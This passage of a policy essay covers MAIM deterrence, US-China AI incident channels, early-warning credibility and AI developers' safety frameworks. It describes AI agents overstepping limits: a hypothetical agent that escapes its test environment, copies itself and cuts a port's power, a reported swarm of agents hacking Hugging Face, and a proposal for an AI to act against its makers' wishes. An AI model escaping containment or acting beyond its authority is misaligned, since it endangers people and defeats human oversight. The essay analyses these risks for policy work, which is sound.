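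Like Arbel and Tokson, Wildeford and Delaney question whether any state can gain a decisive lead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they note that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could become an overwhelming one through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They say that most leading AI companies are planning for this, and that states cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

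Mazarr expects slower and more uneven progress, with many small steps and long delays before discoveries become usable weapons. He adds that most reports on Chinese official thinking suggest Beijing also sees a gradual contest, in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mueller points out that if China is content to follow closely behind, it would rather steal American research than destroy it.

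Chinese officials have shown some signs of growing alarm about AI. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that in September China's minister of state security described American AI as a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure, while the country's internet regulator warned of advanced models escaping their test environments. But a government worried about its infrastructure can improve its defences, so it has much less reason to attack a data centre abroad than a government that expects foreign domination.

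War games offer a little evidence of what leaders might do if they did expect it. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game about the AI race in which teams play governments and companies. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the game's developers said this concern had grown over time. These results support the prediction that states will consider such attacks, although players risk nothing by ordering one. They are weaker evidence that the threat of attack deters, because in each game where force was used, the leader had pressed on until somebody attacked.

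Delaney estimates the probability of each step in this reasoning, with China as the state making the threat. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that it will mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one researcher's judgements, and because they require China to attack, they suit coercion better than deterrence, where a threat that worked perfectly would require no attacks.

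### Missed signs and false alarms

MAIM depends on each side knowing roughly what the other has built. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can know this well enough, because they can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had used better algorithms and much less hardware than their American competitors. A breakthrough may also come too quickly for spies to report it, and they have many laboratories and sites to watch.

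Arnold describes two mistakes American officials could make. They might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it was about to build superintelligence, and order sabotage when the chips were actually for a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new design and respond too late. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely. Each side may also think that its rival is about to strike out of the same fear, and so strike first.

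A calculation with invented numbers shows how common false alarms could be. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is close to superintelligence. An intelligence agency raises the alarm 90% of the time when the rival is close and 10% of the time when it is not. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5%. About two alarms in three would be false, even though the agency is right 90% of the time.

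Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of conflict, but they attribute this to the race, not to MAIM. They argue that without talks and verification, frightened states would have even less information. They are right about the source of the problem, but a misjudgement becomes more dangerous once a state has prepared an attack and promised to carry it out. Arnold's objection is weaker for very large training projects than for advances in algorithms.

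### Drawing a line

Even a state with excellent intelligence has to decide when to act. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected that AI development has no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack. They warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for an ill-defined moment of danger.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold for sabotage called the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They argue that a rival would clearly be justified in disrupting this. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that the process might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that by most projections it would take months or years, and that verification would let states agree on earlier thresholds with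 more room for error.

They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. Mueller also sees an advantage in vagueness, since an opponent who knows exactly where a line is can safely go right up to it.

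The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. An attack that blacks out a country is a single event that everyone notices, so the only uncertainty is how the victim will respond. Research is automated gradually and in private. Companies already use AI for part of the work, and a state could automate a little more each month without taking any step that looked worth a war. Delaney calls these salami-slicing tactics. Hendrycks and Khoja have shown that a vague threshold can deter an abrupt move, but they have no equally good answer to a gradual one.

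### Does sabotage cost the racer enough?

A state that builds superintelligence in defiance of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) risks losing mainly the project, whereas a nuclear attacker risks losing its cities. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project too.

Suppose a state values winning the race at W, holding back at R, and racing but suffering successful sabotage at S. If the sabotage succeeds with probability p, the state can expect (1 − p)W + pS from racing. It does better to hold back when:

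p > (W − R) / (W − S)

If sabotage leaves the state as well off as restraint would, S equals R and p would have to be greater than 1, so no threat could deter it. This is the extreme case of the RAND objection. If W is 10, R is 4 and S is 2, the state holds back when sabotage has more than a 75% chance of success. That threshold falls to 50% if harsher sabotage lowers S to −2, or if S stays at 2 and making restraint more attractive raises R to 6.

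Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a racer that defies the threat has to spend heavily on protection and face a rival that keeps escalating. In the formula, these extra burdens lower both W and S. They also argue that MAIM is useful even if it fails to stop the race. If states reserve their worst threats for the most dangerous methods, such as the intelligence recursion, a determined racer has some reason to choose safer ones. Their response answers the RAND objection as long as the extra burdens are large, though making restraint more rewarding would have the same effect with less risk of war.

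Some critics go further and claim that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, because superintelligence could be worth so much that racing is always better than restraint. The threshold does approach 100% as W grows without limit. But by that reasoning, no threat that was less than certain could ever deter. The argument also leaves out the chance that the winner loses control of the superintelligence, and a state that takes this chance seriously will put a lower value on winning.

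*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, presents a formal model with an equilibrium, but not the one that supporters of MAIM want. The model begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would see the most economic growth if both cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding destabilising new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry more unstable. It is discouraging that repetition doesn't help here, because in game theory it often supports cooperation by letting players punish cheating later. Cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI becomes possible when the model includes dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse and loss of control.

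In this equilibrium, both states carry out sabotage, whereas under MAIM most sabotage is supposed to remain a threat. The claim that no equilibrium exists therefore looks wrong, but the worry behind it still applies, because states might settle into constant attacks on each other's projects instead of mutual restraint.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes an agreement among states to deter racing. They would publicly commit to punishing any defector severely enough to outweigh its gains. Because a state with superintelligence may be too powerful to punish, they would also address the commitment to the future AI system, stating what it should do to remedy the defection that created it. This could work only if the system cared about the agreement and could act against its makers' wishes, and a developer might be able to prevent both.

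### Reading a rival's actions

MAIM requires no goodwill, which is its main attraction for states that would never sign a treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence, unlike a race, slows both sides down. But each side still has to interpret the other's actions correctly, and distrust makes that harder.

When a laboratory's training run fails, the cause may be a fault in its own code, a criminal, a foreign government sending a warning or a rival trying to get ahead. Fearon notes that armed forces that suspect hostile code in their systems similarly cannot tell whether the enemy caused a failure. He thinks this could slightly favour peace, since commanders who doubt their own equipment will hesitate to start a war. Under MAIM, the same uncertainty could make conflict more likely if a government mistakes an ordinary fault for sabotage and retaliates.

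Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that MAIM does not depend on attribution, the ability to tell who carried out an attack. A developer that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason to hold back, no matter who would do it. Yet they also expect early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. To understand the warning, the rival has to know that the damage was deliberate, who caused it and what would make it stop, so anonymous sabotage can delay a project but is a poor way to negotiate.

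Secrecy also tempts states to attack more often than deterrence requires. Mueller notes that a state confident of hiding its role is very hard to deter with threats of retaliation. A state that is losing the race might also accept open retaliation in kind if the exchange harms the leader more.

The target must also believe that the attacks will end if it shows restraint. Delaney argues that if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, the United States would probably escalate. He expects that a China worried enough to attack would also be willing to accept limits on itself. But American officials would have to see those limits working before they trusted them. In the formula above, doubt about the rival's restraint lowers R, so the more distrust there is, the more effective a state's threat must be to get the same result. According to Mueller, such promises work best when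 the benefits last only as long as the good behaviour does.

### Leaving projects exposed

RAND researchers have proposed alternatives to MAIM that would protect AI projects instead of threatening them. Under Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium plan, the United States and China would first formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also gather better intelligence, try to stay roughly level with the other, and conceal, disperse and harden its facilities so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, but they don't aim to win the race or slow it.

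These plans contradict MAIM on whether a state should protect its projects from attack. As Mueller observes in his chapter, a state cannot both protect its projects as well as possible to discourage attacks and leave them vulnerable to reassure its rivals. Protection makes sense if the greater danger is a war over a misread signal. But if the greater danger is a rival's project that escapes control, protection removes a way to stop it, and neither Mazarr's promises nor a dispersed industry would replace that option.

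Leaving projects exposed would also undermine efforts to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM should oppose the highest level of security for AI laboratories, so that rivals can see what they are doing and use cyberattacks before resorting to missiles. But developers have reason to close those gaps, since spies could also use them to steal model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers succeed, MAIM would rely on the threat of missile strikes alone, which the two consider dangerously unstable.

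## Warning each other of accidents and incidents

States that have prepared to sabotage each other's AI projects are likely to suspect sabotage when something goes wrong. A channel for reporting incidents gives their governments a chance to explain an accident before it leads to conflict.

Suppose an American company is testing how well a new AI agent can hack. The agent escapes from its test environment, copies itself across the internet and cuts the power to a Chinese port during a dispute over Taiwan. Chinese investigators trace the code to the United States within an hour and suspect the attack is the start of a war. The company has not yet noticed that the agent has escaped. China's leaders must decide whether to strike back before a larger attack could cripple their forces. If they start to prepare, American officials will see the preparations and may not know the reason for them.

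Part of the invented case has already happened. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). In the invented case, a quick explanation from Washington would give China a reason to wait. But a real attacker would also claim the damage was an accident, so the explanation has to reach the right people and give them some reason to believe it.

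### What a working channel needs

The governments have to agree beforehand on what calls for a warning. If the threshold is too high, officials will wait until they are certain, and the warning will come too late to prevent damage such as a port losing power. If it is too low, they will send so many trivial notices that the other side stops reading them. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes a definition. It describes an AI incident as a distinct event in which the malfunction, misuse, hacking or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This leaves out slow problems such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. It is less clear whether the definition covers an agent that has escaped but not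 yet damaged anything, which is when a warning would do the most good.

A hotline needs people on duty at both ends who know enough about AI to judge what they hear and can reach their leaders quickly. The Defence Telephone Link, the existing line between American and Chinese defence officials, requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and Elmgren and Koh doubt that the people on such lines have that knowledge.

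The recipient needs proof that a message came from the other government. AI can now imitate a minister's voice, and an agent that has already broken into government networks might forge a written message too. So a channel needs its own equipment, and secret keys that the two sides exchange in advance. On the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow, each government encoded its messages with key tapes that its embassy had delivered to the other side. The recipient can use such keys to verify who sent a message, but not whether it is true.

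A standard form would save officials from arguing over wording in an emergency. In the port case, the Americans would have to explain what the agent is, when it escaped, whether anyone ordered the attack and how to shut it down. The shutdown instructions would be the most valuable part because Chinese engineers could try them at once, and if they worked, Beijing would have some evidence that Washington wanted the attack to stop.

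An unanswered message is dangerous because the sender cannot tell whether nobody has read it or the recipient is preparing to retaliate. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), global risk researcher Christian Ruhl has suggested a text line on which an official can acknowledge a message without formally replying. Even an official too junior to promise anything could then confirm that a warning had arrived.

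People also have to use the line when nothing is wrong. American and Soviet operators sent each other test messages every hour, including passages of literature, so they would soon notice a fault. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing likewise need a habit of talking, because without one the first call in years would itself be alarming.

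### How earlier channels performed

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It was a telegraph link, which gave each side time to read carefully before answering. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War in 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American planes were flying towards the ship. Freeman and McFarland report that the two governments used the line dozens of times, and that in 1983 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it "invaluable in major crises". Both governments had a strong reason to answer because they feared a nuclear war.

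The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with everyday encounters that might cause a crisis. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The agreement required captains to keep their distance, use agreed signals and not aim weapons at each other's ships in mock attacks. The navies reported incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them, even in the early 1980s, when relations were very bad. Dangerous encounters became rarer but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute about the right of passage that the agreement had not settled. An equivalent for AI would need rules for testing dangerous agents and a way to report their escape.

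The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 1998, provided for regular meetings but had no comparable rules for captains and pilots. In April of that year the two governments also announced a secure telephone link between their presidents. They agreed on the defence link in 2008 and added a line for cybercrime in 2016. Freeman and McFarland describe how China responded when American officials tried to get in touch during a crisis:

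| Year | Incident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American planes bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledge American radio messages, then ignore them |
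| 2020 | China fears that President Trump will start a military crisis before the election | General Mark Milley reaches his Chinese counterpart and reassures him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister refuses the defence secretary's call |

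After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed into American airspace, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin tried the defence link, which American officials thought the two countries had set up for exactly this kind of event. China's defence ministry replied that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Better equipment would not have helped, because China had decided not to talk.

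China has usually been willing to negotiate new lines once a crisis is over. The presidential link came out of talks that began after the 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. China also resumed the maritime consultations in 2024, after suspending them in 2022 to protest Pelosi's visit. The record may look worse than it is, since a call that quietly settles a problem rarely makes the news. Even so, an American official would be unwise to count on China to answer.

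### The seatbelt objection

Freeman and McFarland write that Chinese leaders effectively regard crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders". The American navy may sail closer to China if it can explain itself by telephone, just as a driver who feels protected may drive faster. Experts on Chinese policy add that Beijing sees agreed rules for such encounters as a way to legitimise the American patrols it wants to stop.

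China has other reasons to leave a call unanswered. Its strategists describe crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, and early reassurance would give up that advantage. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the weaker military power cannot safely be as open as the stronger one. Junior officials who talk to a foreign government also risk accusations of disloyalty, so nobody answers until the top leaders settle on a position, which may take days.

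The objection partly applies to AI. Patrols are deliberate and an AI agent's escape is not, but companies do choose how fast to work and how carefully to test. If officials expect to be able to explain accidents away, they may tolerate more of them. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect in their model, where safer technology sometimes made a race more dangerous.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect would have to be. Suppose that AI accidents seriously damage a rival country twice in a decade, and that each has a 10% chance of leading to armed conflict without a channel and a 4% chance with one. The channel then lowers the expected number of conflicts from 0.2 to 0.08. Accidents would have to increase from two to five to cancel this gain, since 5 × 0.04 is 0.2. The extra accidents would also do damage themselves, so the break-even point is actually lower. Still, a channel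 between two governments is unlikely to make companies that much more careless, because they already pay for many of their own accidents.

A more serious doubt is whether China would answer. Freeman and McFarland attribute the success of 2020 to China's fear that an American attack might be imminent, which made an explanation welcome. Chinese leaders would therefore have good reason to take a call about the darkened port. They had no such fear over the balloon, which would be the closer precedent if the agent had escaped from a Chinese laboratory and damaged an American port. Beijing would then have to admit a failure at home, and the officials who knew about it might lack permission to speak.

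### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China had held one round of government talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. After that visit, China's foreign ministry announced an official AI dialogue. Elmgren and Koh recount that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected discussions within about two months on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. But Lim and Kok report that the two sides did not formalise the dialogue in May.

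In July, former American officials defended the talks as a source of insight into China's AI advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reveal as little as possible. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem with inspectors.

The United States and China kept negotiating despite open hostility over AI. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models, which China denied. On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and said the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global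 Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi approved the channel during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. The White House announced it in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese statement. Both governments promised a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Americans wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese wrote "AI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American wording is not limited to systems far better than people.

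The next round of the dialogue was due by November according to the American text and in November according to the Chinese one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both commitments. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, and described the Chinese statement as "light on details".

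On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that his foreign minister, Wang Yi, had gone further in October by proposing that the two countries discuss global rules. Trump warned at the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects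 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the incident channel.

It also does not mention the agreement on military AI, which Bessent described on American television the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first promise is broader, because it would require a person to take part even when a drone chooses a minor target, while the second would leave that choice to the drone. Without the details that Udinmwen found missing, a person could be "involved" merely by approving a computer's recommendation in a few seconds.

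The agreement has a precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment also matters to the incident channel, because a warning can prevent retaliation only if someone can read it before the retaliation begins. But a promise about military decisions does not stop a civilian company's agent from escaping.

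The September agreement left the practical work undone. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The announcements from Washington, Beijing and Shenzhen can be set against what a working channel needs:

| What a channel needs | What the governments have announced | What Elmgren and Koh propose |
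|---|---|---|
| Trigger for notice | "Incidents", without a definition | An event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Staff | Not specified | Diplomats and technical specialists from civilian agencies |
| Authentication | Not specified | Not specified |
| Message content | Not specified | Technical facts on a standard form, without blame |
| Expected response | Not specified | Voluntary use, with no enforceable duties |
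| Routine use | A dialogue, with a round due in November | Regular exchanges outside emergencies |

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their agenda already includes tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce, and the AI talks have so far been part of the same trade negotiations. This lets senior officials who meet often discuss AI, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks.

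### Designs for the channel

Elmgren and Koh want to protect the channel from such quarrels by limiting it to facts about dangers that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, and thefts by criminals. Officials would use other channels to discuss deliberate attacks by a state. Neither government would have to make concessions or disclose anything it wanted to keep secret.

The State Department would run the American side of the channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with leading AI developers. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notices about nuclear forces with Moscow. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are often among the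 first things China suspends.

Making the channel voluntary makes it easier for governments to accept, but it leaves out the incidents they would most like to conceal. The channel also depends on knowing whether an incident is an accident or an attack, which Chinese leaders would not know in the hour after the port went dark. A government should therefore be able to send a warning before anyone knows which it is.

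*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a separate IAPS proposal by Godek and Elmgren, puts more weight on regular meetings. It recommends a standing body modelled on the maritime consultations of 1998. Its members would agree on definitions, exchange information, write warning procedures and review incidents. Subgroups would include people from industry and cover military and civilian AI, while existing defence communication lines would handle physical encounters between military systems.

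Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. The maritime consultations partly support this, since they resumed after China suspended them. But a body that covers military AI, civilian AI, industry and cybersecurity has a broad subject. It could prepare definitions and review past incidents, as the navies did under the 1972 agreement, while a smaller technical team handled emergencies.

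Companies are likely to know about an accident before any government does. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed system lacked a key element, private companies. If the company in the port scenario waited a day to tell Washington, Beijing would find out a day late even if the channel between the two governments worked perfectly. Elmgren and Koh admit that neither country has a mature system for reporting incidents at home, but they would open the channel anyway, because building such systems may take too long.

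In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), Ruhl argues for a dedicated line. Freeman and McFarland agree that text has advantages over speech, partly because a written message can wait while Chinese officials consult their superiors. They would also keep several other channels open, including a non-partisan American coordinator who stays in the post when the president changes. Another is contact between retired officers and independent experts, who helped bring China's fears to the Pentagon's attention in 2020. Unofficial contacts are slower than a hotline and cannot commit a government, but they may survive when Beijing has cut off official ones.

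Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that a notification system does not require strategic trust, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable. This recognition is enough to set up a line, but it won't by itself make the recipient believe the warnings sent over it.

### When a warning looks like a manoeuvre

Lim and Kok report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in his September essay calling for a slowdown, also warned that America and other countries would be in serious danger if China took the lead. A Chinese official could easily conclude that the proposed slowdown was meant to preserve an American lead, even if every warning in the essay was sincere.

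*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two competing laboratories, each with a private system that gives early evidence of danger. Each laboratory must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The paper finds a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that what happens now depends on the past as well as on present conditions. The laboratories wait until the risk is extremely high before acting because each fears losing its place in the race, so even compelling warnings do not lead to joint action.

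A simpler example with invented numbers shows how history can matter. Each laboratory would lose 10 in a catastrophe, and loses 1 if it starts a safety project. If neither starts a project, the chance of catastrophe is r. One project halves that chance and two eliminate it. A laboratory that starts a project alone also falls behind and loses another 3, while its rival gains 1 from pulling ahead.

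If both laboratories are racing, each can expect to lose 10r by carrying on and 5r + 4 by starting a project alone, so it starts one only if r is above 80%. If both already have projects, a laboratory that drops its own faces an expected loss of 5r but saves the cost of 1 and gains a lead worth 1, so it keeps the project as long as r is above 40%.

Now suppose both laboratories learn that r is 60%. If they were already careful, they stay careful and lose 1 each, but if they were racing, they keep racing and can expect to lose 6 each. Racing laboratories can avoid the larger loss only if they become careful together. They could do that if each believed the other's warning and expected the other to become careful too.

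However, a laboratory that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the rival sees a 10% chance of serious danger, and an honest laboratory would warn it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A warning should then raise the rival's estimate to 50%, because true and false warnings are equally likely (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). If the laboratory instead warned half the time when there was no danger, a warning should raise the estimate only to about 17%. The rival would probably carry on, even though the warning might be true.

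The paper finds that a laboratory can also undermine trust in any evidence it and a rival share if it discloses evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe. If a laboratory runs 20 independent tests on a harmless system, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look alarming. A rival that sees only that result, and doesn't know how many other tests were run, has good reason to ignore it.

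According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the recipient can almost verify the evidence itself. If the recipient in the example of the exaggerating sender could expose 80% of the false warnings, a warning that survived its checks would again raise the estimated chance of danger to 50%. This limits what warnings can do, because a recipient that can almost verify a danger is also close to discovering it unaided. The warning may then save only a few weeks or months. A laboratory far behind has the most to learn from a warning but is the least able to check it.

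How easily the United States or China could check a warning from the other depends largely on which model it concerns. American researchers can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it themselves, but Chinese researchers cannot do this with a private American model. They would need a description of the tests, all the results, and a system of their own advanced enough to show similar behaviour. American developers might have to let them query the model under supervision, without giving them access to the weights.

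Governments could make this easier by agreeing on the tests before there is anything to report. If both sides promised to run the same 20 tests and publish every result, neither could report only the most frightening one. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a start. A sender could also stop its own work before asking its rival to stop, which would set back a government that was bluffing. The rival would still have to confirm that the work had stopped, which is difficult when the research uses only a small number of chips.

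## What competing developers promise, and when the promises give way

A company can promise, before any warning appears, to hold back a model that is too dangerous, and many developers have done so in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But a company that keeps its promise while its rivals continue may lose customers and researchers to them, so developers have written exceptions into their rules.

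### From test to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists capabilities that call for extra protection. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Staff test whether a model has this ability. If it does, the company applies safeguards, including AI classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, rewards for outsiders who find a way past the classifiers, and tighter security for the model's weights.

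At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the executives who decide whether safeguards are good enough are also responsible for keeping up with competitors. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders approve or reject recommendations about safeguards, with oversight from a board committee.

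The threshold for automated AI research is harder to apply than the one for weapons. It also matters more in a race, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring all the other dangers sooner. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Because progress compounds, doubling its speed squares a year's gain. If more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of training by nine each year, the threshold is a factor of 81 in one year, which would normally take two.

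Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it changed the definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, steady progress does not count, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI's help. Anthropic has also stopped listing the exact controls that future models will need. It now looks for a strong argument that a developer has contained the risk, and concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as one.

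### How a rival's conduct changes the rules

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Under its four conditions for doing so, OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The condition about overall risk would rule out most adjustments if read strictly, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the condition.

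Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only some developers adopt them. The company warned that its own adoption of these safeguards might depend on what other developers did.

Anthropic's current policy works the other way round from OpenAI's clause. OpenAI starts with a strict rule and may relax it if a rival is careless. Anthropic starts with plans that it expects to carry out whatever others do, and separately recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry. Of these it writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises more only in certain situations, most of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research:

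| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
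| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | Nothing specific, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

The last row describes the situation people fear in a technology race. Even the second promise depends on strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards, and Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The policy also allows what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. If the company concludes that AI systems like its own create a high level of risk, it may still go ahead, partly on the grounds that its models add little to the danger from everyone else's. It must then report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must approve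 the report.

Five developers could all make this argument. If each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 23%, and removing any one of them lowers it by only about four percentage points. If all five cut their own risk to 2%, the total falls below 10%.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that promise (Anthropic, 2026).

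Anthropic said it faced a collective action problem, which no developer could solve alone. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

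Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because keeping it might one day be against its interests, but a promise to pause is useful only if a company keeps it in exactly that case. But Anthropic had always been free to rewrite its policy, so the old promise was weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that the company was replacing hard commitments with its own judgement of what was reasonable. Still, he preferred that it drop the commitments openly now rather than silently later, especially just before a release.

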